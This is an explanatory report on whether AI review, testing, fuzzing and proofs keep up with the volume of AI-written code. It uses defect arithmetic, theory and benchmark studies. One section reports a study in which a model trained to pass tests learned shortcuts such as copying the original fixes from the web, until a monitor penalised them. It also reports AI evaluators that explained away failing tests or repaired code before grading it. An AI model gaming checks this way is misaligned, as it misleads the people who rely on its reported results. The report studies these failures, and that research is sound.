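# Whether AI's ability to check code keeps up with the code AI writes

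## Terms, and how to tell whether checking keeps up

AI models now write a large share of new software, and programmers use the same models to check it. The models read proposed code for mistakes, search finished programs for security holes, repair what they find and prove parts of programs correct. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) starts by observing that AI can write code faster than people can review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that models' ability to verify code must grow with their ability to generate it. Whether checking is keeping up depends a good deal on what one counts.

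### One change, from writing to release

Take a shop whose website lists a customer's past orders, ten to a page. A developer asks an AI model for a function (a small reusable piece of program) that works out how many pages the list needs, with a ceiling of 100. The model writes this, in the programming language Python:

```
def page_count(orders, size):
    pages = orders // size + 1
    if pages > 100:
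        pages = 100
    return pages
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. With 25 orders the division gives 2 and the function adds 1, so the customer correctly gets three pages. With 20 orders the division also gives 2, so the customer still gets three pages, but the third is blank. A fault like this, which makes code behave differently than intended, is called a defect or bug.

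A blank page is a minor problem. But suppose the same change takes the customer's number from the web address and never checks that it belongs to the logged-in user. Anyone could then read a stranger's orders by typing a different number. That defect is a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could exploit it.

The model then writes two tests, short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The function passes both, one with 25 orders and one with 5,000. Neither test exposes the blank page, because 25 is not a multiple of ten and the ceiling hides the extra page at 5,000. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) uses a very similar flaw to show how a model can leave the same gap in a function and in its tests. Next, an automatic scanner reads the code without running it and looks for patterns that often mean trouble, such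 as text from a web form that goes straight into a database command. The scanner misses the flaw because adding 1 to a number is not one of those patterns.

The developer now opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can review before anyone merges it. In code review, a person or a model reads the change to find defects. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The reviewer comments, the author revises, automated tests run again to catch anything the revision broke, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer accepts the change. If the blank page passes all these checks and reaches customers, it is called an escaped defect.

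Often the model that wrote the code, or a closely related model, also reviews it. This is same-model review, and the worry is that a model that failed to handle exact multiples of ten when writing the code will also miss the mistake when reviewing it.

Any reviewer, human or AI, also has to know what the shop wants. For a customer with no orders, the function returns one page. The shop may want a page that says "no orders yet", or this may be a second bug. A reviewer can't tell which from the code alone and needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. Here it would be "the smallest number of pages that holds all the orders, but at least 1 and at most 100". Zietsman argues that without a specification, a reviewer checks the code against itself rather than against what it was intended to do.

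A mathematical specification also allows a machine-checked proof that code meets the specification, in which a small trusted program has verified every step. Such a proof covers every input, not just the two that a pair of tests would cover. Nobody could complete one for the five lines above, because 20 orders is a counterexample. But if the author had mistakenly included the extra page in the specification, the proof would succeed even though the code still produced a blank page.

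### Counting what escapes

Two more quantities turn this story into arithmetic. Defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. The catch rate, which researchers also call recall, is the share of the defects present that a check finds. Then, with lines counted in thousands:

**escaped defects = lines written × defect density × (1 − catch rate)**

Say the shop's developers write 100,000 lines a year with 5 defects per thousand lines, or 500 defects in total. If the checks together catch 80% of them, 100 escape. If AI then quadruples the output to 400,000 lines at the same defect density, there are 2,000 defects, and checks that still catch 80% miss 400. To hold escapes at 100, the checks would have to catch 1,900 of the 2,000, or 95%.

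Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% cuts missed defects from one in five to one in twenty, which offsets a fourfold increase in code. The miss rate has to fall by the same factor as volume rises, so another fourfold increase would require catching 98.75% of defects. Defect density matters just as much as volume. If it doubled during the first fourfold increase, the checks would need to catch 97.5%, and if it fell to a quarter, 80% would still be enough.

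Keeping the total constant is a demanding standard, and one can reasonably prefer a weaker one. At a constant 80%, each line is as safe as before, and someone who uses one program of unchanged size notices no difference, but there are more faults overall because there is more software. The identity also counts the blank page and the leaked orders equally, so a team could keep its count constant while a larger share of the faults became serious.

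This way of counting is older than AI coding. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, calculates the share of defects that a team removes before delivery. If developers found 90 defects and customers report 10 more in the first 90 days, the team removed 90%. COQUALMO, a model of software quality by Sunita Chulani and Barry Boehm, splits the removal into stages. As *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues) explains, the model uses the size of the software to estimate how many defects were introduced, then multiplies that number by the share left after each of automated analysis, peer review and testing. If scanning removes 20% of the shop's defects, review removes half of the rest, and testing removes half of what is left after review, the share remaining is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, which matches the 80% catch rate in the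 example.

The multiplication is only safe if the checks fail independently. Suppose the shop adds an AI reviewer that would catch 80% of all defects on its own. If its misses are unrelated to those of the existing checks, only 4% of defects get past everything. The combined catch rate is then 96%, enough to absorb the fourfold growth. If the new reviewer misses exactly the defects that the other checks miss, the combined rate stays at 80%. Zietsman argues against same-model review for this reason, since a writer and a reviewer with the same training are likely to share blind spots.

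Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many defects are present, including those nobody has found. The usual solution is to wait for more to turn up. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, defines a "defect detection percentage" in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* as the number of defects found by one level of testing, divided by that number plus all defects found afterwards by any means. The percentage can only fall as time passes. Jones points out that a benchmarking group that waits 30 days reports higher percentages than he gets after 90, only because it waits less time.

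Another way is to plant defects and see how many the checks find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of this kind on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes as controls. The controls matter because a checker that rejected everything would catch every planted defect.

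A third option is to have several inspectors check the same code in turn, each removing the defects they find, as in *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*. In the simplest case, if one inspector finds 40 defects and an equally skilled second inspector then finds 20 more, each is probably finding about half of the defects present. The code therefore began with around 80 defects, and about 20 remain. If the inspectors are two copies of one AI model, this estimate can be badly wrong. The second copy may find little because it misses the same kinds of defects as the first, which makes the code look cleaner than it is.

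Precision measures false alarms: it is the share of a checker's reports that are real defects. If a program contains 40 defects and a checker files 50 reports, of which 30 are real, its catch rate is 75% and its precision is 60%. Somebody then has to triage the reports, which means sorting them into real and false, and by severity. A checker that reports every possible defect, however doubtful, will usually catch more real ones but require more triage.

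### Three meanings of complexity

People who worry that checking isn't keeping up with AI-written software often say the software is becoming more complex, but they can mean quite different things by "complex."

Sometimes they mean there is more code. That increases "lines written" in the identity, which raises escapes even if every line is as simple as before.

They may instead mean that single changes are getting larger. A thousand pull requests of ten lines contain as much code as one pull request of ten thousand lines, but the reviewer of the large one has to keep far more in mind at once. If larger changes do harm, they do it mainly by lowering the catch rate.

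Or they mean that the code is more intricate, with more branches, more dependencies and more ways for parts to affect each other. Intricacy is the hardest of these changes to measure and potentially the most damaging because it can raise defect density and lower the catch rate at the same time.

The best-known attempt is Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) defines it using a diagram with a dot for each step of the program and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of dots, plus 2. If each line of the shop's function is a dot, there are five dots and five arrows: from line 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to either 4 or 5, and from 4 to 5. The complexity is therefore 5 − 5 + 2 = 2. Adding one to the number of yes-or-no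 decisions gives the same answer. Exempting some customers from the ceiling would take another decision and raise the complexity to 3, while adding fifty lines that only print headings would leave it at 2. Watson and McCabe show a 282-line function with complexity 1 and a 30-line function with complexity 28, so length is a poor guide to intricacy.

The shop's function shows two limits of cyclomatic complexity. The function has a complexity of 2, so two tests can cover both routes, but the tests with 25 and 5,000 orders do this and still miss the bug. The measure also leaves out interactions between a function and other code. Suppose that another programmer noticed the blank page long ago and made the page footer subtract 1 from the count. Correcting `page_count` now will break the footer for customers with 20 orders, though both pieces of code look trivial. The number of such problems can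 grow faster than the code does, since ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and twenty parts in 190.

### Ability, coverage and closure

"Keeping up" is ambiguous too. It can refer to ability (whether the checker can find the defect in a piece of code that has one), coverage (whether every change gets checked), or closure (whether someone fixes the defects that the checks find).

The identity assumes full coverage, meaning that the checker reads every change, and full closure, meaning that developers fix every defect it reports. A defect that a reviewer reported and nobody repaired does users as much harm as one that nobody noticed, which is why Jones counts only defects "found and repaired". Suppose a checker reads 80% of all changes and finds 90% of the defects in them, and developers fix 75% of the reported defects before release. If defects are spread evenly across the changes, the share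 removed is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%. A laboratory test would accurately measure the checker's detection rate as 90%, but 46% of the defects would still reach users.

So one study can find that a tool succeeds in one of these senses while another finds that the same tool fails in a different one. A company may review every pull request with a model that misses most serious bugs, which is full coverage with little ability. A model may find hundreds of real vulnerabilities in software maintained by two part-time volunteers, far more than they can fix, so closure falls far behind ability. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares companies that buy AI coding tools without budgeting for verification to a factory that adds machines upstream but no inspectors. The machines produce work faster, and the queue for inspection grows. If managers respond by letting some of that work through uninspected,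 coverage falls, even if the inspectors are as able as before.

Faulty repairs also complicate closure. In one of his worked examples, Jones assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. At that rate, fixing 1,000 bugs creates 70 new ones, which then have to go through the checks too.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single method measures everything in the identity. To tell whether checking keeps up with writing, one needs the same measurement at different dates, or on older and newer models.

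Theoretical arguments can show, under stated assumptions, whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, but they don't give defect counts. Defect density is best estimated by measuring AI-written code, though such measurements include only the defects that the researchers' tools and tests detect. A better scanner can therefore raise the measured defect density of unchanged code.

Tests on known bugs measure ability, because the researchers know what there is to find. Trębacz and colleagues note that when a reviewer reports something new, such a test cannot determine whether it is a real defect. Published bugs also become less useful for testing over time, since later models may have been trained on the fixes. Experiments on review can vary one thing at a time, such as the size of a change or whether a person or a model wrote it, so they are the best way to learn what lowers the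 catch rate. However, an experiment that ends at the review does not show what would have happened after release.

Repair tests give evidence about closure, but a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, as happened with the shop's function. Machine-checked proofs remove this doubt about the code they cover, but they don't show whether other code is correct or whether the specification has mistakes.

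Searches of widely used software show whether models can find real bugs that people overlooked, sometimes for years. Since nobody knows how many bugs remain, we can count the bugs a search finds but can't calculate a catch rate. A rising count may mean that the searchers are improving, that the software is getting worse, or that more searching is being done.

Studies across many companies come closest to what users experience. They can track how many changes get a review, how long fixes take and how often releases fail. But they can't easily establish cause, because companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest in many other ways. A close study of a single company can trace code from writing to failure in use, but it relies on what that company chooses to record and publish.

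## Arguments from theory about whether checking is easier than writing

One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. The shop's `page_count` function fails on an order history of exactly 20 orders, and anyone who knows that 20 orders fill two pages can confirm this in seconds. Writing a correct function is harder because only a few of the vast number of possible programs work. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he gives the examples of sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code but can be quickly checked to see if it works.

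The website is a weaker example than the sudoku. Checking all 27 of a sudoku's rows, columns and boxes rules out every possible error. Someone who clicks around a website for ten minutes tries only a few dozen of an enormous number of paths. They would notice if the photos failed to load, but probably not that typing a different customer number opens a stranger's account.

Computer scientists make this distinction precise with the class NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a filled-in grid is the certificate that a sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. The claim that a program has a bug usually fits this pattern, because an input that makes the program fail is a certificate.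 The claim that a program has no bugs doesn't fit, because it covers every input and ordinary code comes without a certificate of correctness, such as a machine-checked proof. Testing every input is rarely practical. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Checking code can mean confirming a reported bug, which is nearly always easier than writing the program. It can also mean finding a bug, or establishing that there isn't one, which may not be easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses this difference to argue that people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in a code base written entirely by a model, but that if another model points out possible bugs, they can judge each one much more easily than they could have found it. The second model then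 does the harder job, so the quality of the check depends on how many bugs it misses.

### Christiano and Wentworth on delegation

Two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, disagree about how generally checking work is easier than doing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that this question explains most of their differences about AI. On his reading, Christiano thinks that solutions are generally easy to verify, so people can safely delegate work, including to AI. Wentworth thinks that buyers usually don't know what to look for. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

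Commenters on the post apply this to software. Suppose someone outsources part of an app and gets back a large amount of C code. They need to check that it does what they wanted and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can do this in principle, but writing the requirements in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter points out that a writer can stick to techniques they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever code they are given.

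In an exchange with Wentworth, Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that when somebody correctly points out a security flaw, others can confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack, and that this is what matters if AI systems do the searching. A client can also send back code that is too hard to follow. Wentworth replied that if some flaws were hard to recognise even after someone had pointed them out, we would mostly not know about them.

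Christiano seems right about reports of bugs in code, since running the program settles most disputes. But after fixing every bug a reviewer reports, a developer may still not know whether the program is free of bugs or the reviewer cannot recognise the ones that remain.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automatic procedure can remove that doubt for every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

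To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the question "does this function ever return a wrong page count?" For any program P, we could write a function that runs P and then, if P finishes, returns a wrong page count. This function returns a wrong count exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

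The theorem leaves a lot open:

- A checker can be right about a great many programs and give no verdict on the rest.
- A checker can err in one direction only, so that it rejects some good programs but never accepts a bad one.
- People and models can prove particular programs correct.
- If every loop and every input has a fixed maximum size, a computer could in principle try every case, although this may take far too long.
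- A search can still find bugs. If a failing input exists and somebody can recognise the failure, trying inputs one after another will eventually reach it.

Rice's theorem also limits human reviewers who follow a fixed procedure, and it was just as true before AI wrote any code. It is therefore not evidence of whether checking is falling behind.

### More parts, more pairs

Program size is a better reason to expect checking to fall behind, because it changes over time. A program with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. If AI then quadruples the program to 400 parts, there are 79,800 pairs, about 16 times as many. Each change also takes more work to check. A new part could conflict with 10 others in a 10-part program and with 100 in a 100-part program, so an equally small change needs ten times as many comparisons.

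Good design prevents most of these possible interactions. If each part may communicate with at most five others, 100 parts have at most 250 permitted pairs, and the number grows only in proportion to the code. A careful writer has to consider interactions as much as a careful checker does. But a writer can still produce code that runs without considering them, while a checker can't finish the job that way. The number of interactions therefore matters most when someone generates code quickly, with little attention to the rest of the system.

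### The claim that the asymmetry has reversed

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba goes further in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). It argues that coding agents, AI models that edit files and run commands on their own, can now easily generate sophisticated candidate solutions, and that verifying them reliably has become the harder problem. The team gives two reasons. First, any check is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and users often can't say what they want until they see a result that lacks it. Second, training makes this mismatch worse, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to exploit whatever the check overlooks.

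The team proposes that a good check should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable check is cheap enough to run at the volume that training requires, a faithful one captures most of what the user intended, and a robust one stays accurate even when a model is trying to exploit it. Most existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user intended. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but models learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive.

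In one of the paper's four sets of experiments, the team trained a model to fix real bugs and rewarded it for passing tests. The model learned shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. Across three benchmarks, 28.57% of its attempts passed using a shortcut and 40.22% passed cleanly. The team then added a monitor that inspected the agent's actions and penalised shortcuts. Passes using a shortcut fell to 0.56% and clean passes rose to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone looking only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the same monitor decides which passes count as clean, so any shortcuts it missed would be counted as clean.

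Web pages were harder to grade with tests. When AI judges scored code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the page in a live browser avoided this problem.

The team also used reactions from its company's engineers during about 125,000 sessions with a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval and 3.5% expressed approval. Training on this feedback raised the score on a private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

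The last experiment is the closest to ordinary code review. Models wrote whole code bases from written specifications, and an AI evaluator had to pick the best of up to four versions. The original project's tests determined which version was best. Better instructions raised the evaluator's success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%. Its mistakes included approving plausible code without running it, explaining away failing tests, and sometimes repairing the code before grading it.

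Almost all of this concerns grading during training, and much of it doesn't apply to finding defects in finished code. An agent that copies the maintainers' fix from the web has cheated, but the code may be good, so 28.57% is not a defect rate. A grader in training also faces a model that has had many attempts at exploiting it, while code reviewers usually see code that nobody has optimized to get past them. This difference shrinks if developers let an agent keep revising until the reviewer stops objecting.

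The team also doesn't measure how hard writing and checking are on a common scale at two dates, so the reversal is more a premise of the paper than a finding. The paper cites Rice's theorem, but the theorem applies equally to code by weak and strong writers, so it can't explain a reversal. One comparison suggests instead that evaluators improve as models do. With the same instructions, Qwen 3.6 Plus picked the best version 62.6% of the time and its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, 67.3%. This is weak evidence, because the newer model's results varied by about 10 points between runs. The argument about intent does apply to finished code, which can also pass every check and still not be what the user wanted.

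### The rising price of the next bug

Even a checker with a perfect specification faces diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied a technique that runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. They analysed more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug.

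Their explanation is simple. Suppose a random input triggers a certain bug with probability p. After n inputs, the chance of having found the bug is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each random input has probability p of triggering a bug, the chance that n inputs find it stays close to zero until n approaches 1/p, then climbs quickly towards one. If each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before, doubling the number of inputs finds about one more bug, so finding ten more takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many inputs.

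This means that keeping the number of escaped defects constant can require search effort to grow much faster than the amount of code. Suppose a program has 20 bugs, each half as easy to find as the last, and a search finds 16 of them, or 80%. If AI now writes four such programs, keeping the total number of escaped bugs at four means finding 19 of the 20 in each, the same rise from 80% to 95% as in the shop's case. Each further bug doubles the effort, so finding three more takes eight times the effort per program, or 32 times the original effort for all four.

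To test the exponential law, Böhme and Falk rescaled the timings of real runs as if the machines had been faster and shared every discovery instantly, rather than running thousands of machines. If anything, this underestimates how much computing the search needs. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated fuzzers sped up more than in proportion to the number of machines, and suggests that this may cast doubt on the law. But faster searching doesn't necessarily make the rarest bugs easy to find. The law also depends on bugs differing enormously in how easy they are to find, and it fails if all are equally easy or only one is left.

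The law's biggest limitation is that it assumes the same fuzzer throughout. Böhme and Falk conclude that when a search stops turning up new bugs, people should build smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines. An AI model that reads code is this kind of change, since it may go straight to a bug that random inputs would hit once in a trillion tries. A new method can make more bugs easier to find, but its own returns may diminish later.

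A similar pattern turned up much earlier in work on software reliability. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*, set out to explain why large systems improve so slowly under testing. A bug that makes a fraction ε of tests fail survives t tests with probability e^(−εt), so any single bug soon disappears. But a large system has many bugs with very different values of ε. If their density is k/ε, for some constant k, then adding up their contributions gives the failure rate of the whole system:

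**∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t**

Testing ten times as long therefore makes failures only ten times rarer. Software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to average 10,000 hours between failures. Earlier measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown this k/t pattern. The number of bugs removed grows only with the logarithm of t, as Böhme and Falk later saw in fuzzing.

The "Murphy's law" in the paper's title is the result that testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the program to pass the tests. Bugs outside the tester's focus remain. Brady and colleagues say this matches their experience that a second tester often quickly found important bugs in software the first had finished testing. This is a reason to hope that using a different checker will help more than having the same one check again.

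### Does a program run out of bugs?

A simple argument for optimism, by contrast, is that a fixed program has finitely many lines and so finitely many bugs. Each correct repair leaves one fewer, and a good enough searcher will eventually remove them all.

Some researchers doubt that this end is near for real software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, meaning that between any two there is always another, as with fractions. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that we must in general assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models a discovery rate that falls over time but has a long tail. It accepts that the supply can't be infinite, but says more creative searching could go on turning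 up vulnerabilities for many years. These arguments don't refute the finite-stock argument for a program that nobody changes, but they do mean that its vulnerabilities would take longer to run out.

New code is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and each year's search removes half of the bugs present. If nobody adds code, fewer than ten remain after seven years. If new code adds 400 bugs a year, the total falls and then settles at 400, because each year 400 new bugs bring it to 800 and the search removes half. If AI quadruples the new code, and with it the new bugs, the total rises to 1,600. To bring it back to 400, the search would have to remove 80% of the bugs each year.

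Brady and colleagues reach a related conclusion about programs built from reused components. The more testing a component has had, the less it adds to the failure rate, so new code causes most of the failures. If an old component has been through a million tests and an otherwise similar new one through 10,000, the new one contributes 100 times as many failures. Better checking could therefore make old, stable software very reliable while people who use fast-growing software see little improvement.

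### Blind spots that repetition can't remove

Running an AI reviewer several times is cheap and catches more errors, but it can't catch errors the reviewer is unable to detect. Suppose the writer makes 100 errors and the reviewer can't detect 20 of them, perhaps because the same model wrote the code. Each independent pass catches 60% of the detectable errors that remain. Three passes leave 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the 80 detectable errors, so they catch 80 × 0.936, or about 75. A reviewer that could detect all 100 would catch about 94 in three passes. With more passes, the first reviewer's total would approach 80 but never exceed it.

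Sequential sampling would miss every error in the blind spot. The first pass finds 48 errors and the second finds about 19, which gives an estimated original total of 80 instead of the actual 100.

Adding a different reviewer helps more than another pass by the same one. Suppose a second model is equally good, but its misses, including its own blind spot, are unrelated to the first model's. Two passes by the first model and one by the second then catch about 83 errors, compared with 75 for three passes by the first.

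Real models do make the same mistake repeatedly, though the clearest figures come from office work. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Code may differ, since running it can expose errors that would go unnoticed in a memo. A model may also still be able to detect a mistake that its attempts share. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model access to the source files, a library of common errors, and instructions to look for evidence against whatever the attempts agreed on. Across five benchmarks, the answers it then selected scored 4.1 points higher on average than a single attempt. Access to the files alone produced only about half of that improvement.

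## How many defects AI-written code contains

Defect density matters as much as the volume of code, and researchers estimate it for AI-written code in two main ways. Some give models set tasks, then scan, test or attack the resulting code. Others compare AI-written and human-written changes in real projects. AI code mostly looks bad on the set tasks. In real projects, the results range from much worse than human code to slightly better.

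### Choosing between safe and unsafe code

Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, tested more than 100 models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). Its researchers wrote 80 short tasks, each a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. In one task, the model has to write code that fetches a user's record from a database, using an ID number that somebody types in. A safe function sends the number to the database separately from the command. An unsafe one inserts the typed text into the command itself, so an attacker can type in a command of their own, which is called SQL injection. The task doesn't mention security, because programmers who ask for code often don't think of it.

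The tasks cover four kinds of flaw in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (a web page runs code that an attacker inserted), log injection (an attacker forges entries in a program's records) and weak encryption. After the model fills the gap, a scanner checks the code for the flaw that the task makes easy to introduce.

In 2025 the models chose the safe version in 55% of tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average at 56%. Of the eleven new models Veracode tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%.

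The 44% failure rate comes from tasks that all involve a choice between a secure and an insecure method. The test doesn't measure how often ordinary code involves such a choice, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of AI code is insecure. If the choice comes up twice in every thousand lines, failing 44% of the time produces about 0.9 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. If it comes up once in ten thousand lines, the figure is about 0.04. Veracode also didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so there is no human score to compare with the AI's 56%, though perhaps most programmers would do better.

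The average pass rate depends heavily on which flaws are tested. In 2026 the models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% of those on encryption, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. Models can learn to write safe database queries routinely, but to prevent cross-site scripting and log injection they have to work out which data might come from an attacker, and Veracode acknowledges that they may be unable to do so.

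Veracode picked flaws that its scanner detects accurately, so that nobody had to check the results by hand. But the scanner never runs the code, so it would pass a function that left out the database query altogether. The researchers checked a small sample and found that this was extremely rare.

### Working features with security holes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, set more realistic tasks and ran the resulting code. They searched the history of open-source Python projects for features whose original code contained a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked a coding agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but gave no security guidance. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions averaged 175 lines.

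Two sets of tests then checked whether the agent's feature worked and whether the old security hole had returned. The agent that completed the most features used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced a working feature in 57% of the 186 tasks, but one without the security hole in only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure.

One task involved the password check in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The secure version does a fake check when an account has no usable password, so the reply always takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the difference in timing, but an attacker could use it to learn which usernames exist.

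Prompting the agent to consider security helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told it exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the risks itself before coding, that share was 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

These are poor results, but they don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The researchers kept a task only if the human developer's original version worked but failed the security tests, so the humans automatically scored 0% on security. The agents made mistakes on most of these tasks too. BaxBench, another benchmark that Zhao and colleagues discuss, has models build the server side of web applications, then tries attacks designed by experts.

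### Loud and silent failures

An agent can run its own code and fix what breaks, which should remove many defects before anyone else sees them. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving six models 40 statistical programming tasks. The success rate was 84% when the models worked as chatbots that wrote a script and stopped. It rose to 97% in the most independent condition, where a model could run its script, revise it and decide when it was finished.

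The agent removed almost all the failures in which the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of those in which the script runs and returns a wrong number.

The percentages imply roughly eleven loud failures and five silent ones per 100 chatbot scripts, and about three failures, mostly silent, per 100 agent scripts. Someone who checks only that a script runs and gives a full set of results would catch the chatbot's eleven loud failures and miss the five silent ones. With the agent's scripts, the same person would miss two or three. Defects fell by about 80%, but missed defects fell only by about half, because the agent had already found the easy ones. A simple check can therefore catch a much smaller share of defects even as the code improves.

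These were short scripts with known answers. In a large program, where nobody knows in advance what every number should be, silent failures may well be a larger share of the total.

### Code that grows round by round

Most tests judge code once, right after the model has written it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code over several rounds. In each of its 36 problems, the agent starts with an empty folder and a description of a small program. After writing the program, it receives a new description with more requirements and has to extend its code without any record of the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. Later rounds add other programming languages, a more powerful kind of search and automatic corrections, so an agent that built the whole tool around Python in the first round has a lot to rewrite.

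None of the 15 models got through any problem without a failure. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the 196 rounds. A round fails if even one test fails, including tests of features from earlier rounds. GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of rounds when only the current round's main behaviour counts. Most of the gap comes from error handling and edge cases that the description didn't spell out, much like an order history of exactly 20 orders in the shop.

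The more unusual part of the study is its measurement of intricacy. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a "mass":

**mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)**

They then defined erosion as the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and two functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The masses are 120, 15 and 15, so erosion is 120/150, or 80%. Splitting the big function into four of 25 lines, with complexities of 4, 4, 4 and 3, reduces erosion to zero without changing what the program does. Erosion therefore measures how much complexity is concentrated in particular functions, which affects how hard the code is to read and change, but it doesn't count defects.

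Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 in the first round to 23.7 in the last. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects.

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in the human projects. This comparison is unreliable because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a human step is the gap between two randomly chosen versions of a project.

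The default instructions, which were only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software used, also seem to cause much of the mess. When the researchers added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. However, the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex's code became tidier and still passed every test in 11.2% of rounds, but the share of rounds in which the main behaviour worked fell from 60.7% to 57.1%. In general, the code started cleaner with the added instructions but still deteriorated from there.

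### AI and human changes side by side

The main reason to study real projects is that set tasks rarely come with a fair human comparison. In *Our new report*, Loker (2025) presents a study by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer. CodeRabbit looked at 470 pull requests from open-source projects, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.83 issues, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the others.

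These are issues per pull request, not per line. If the AI-assisted changes were also 1.7 times as long, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. "Issues" also include untidy formatting and confusing names. The largest difference was in readability, where AI-assisted changes had more than three times as many issues. Errors of logic and correctness, which are closer to what most people mean by bugs, were 75% more common in AI-assisted changes.

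Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives CodeRabbit's figures as 341 critical issues per 100 AI-assisted pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. The human figure implies that the average human change to an open-source project contains 2.4 critical defects, which is hard to believe. More likely, the automated review labels some less serious issues as critical.

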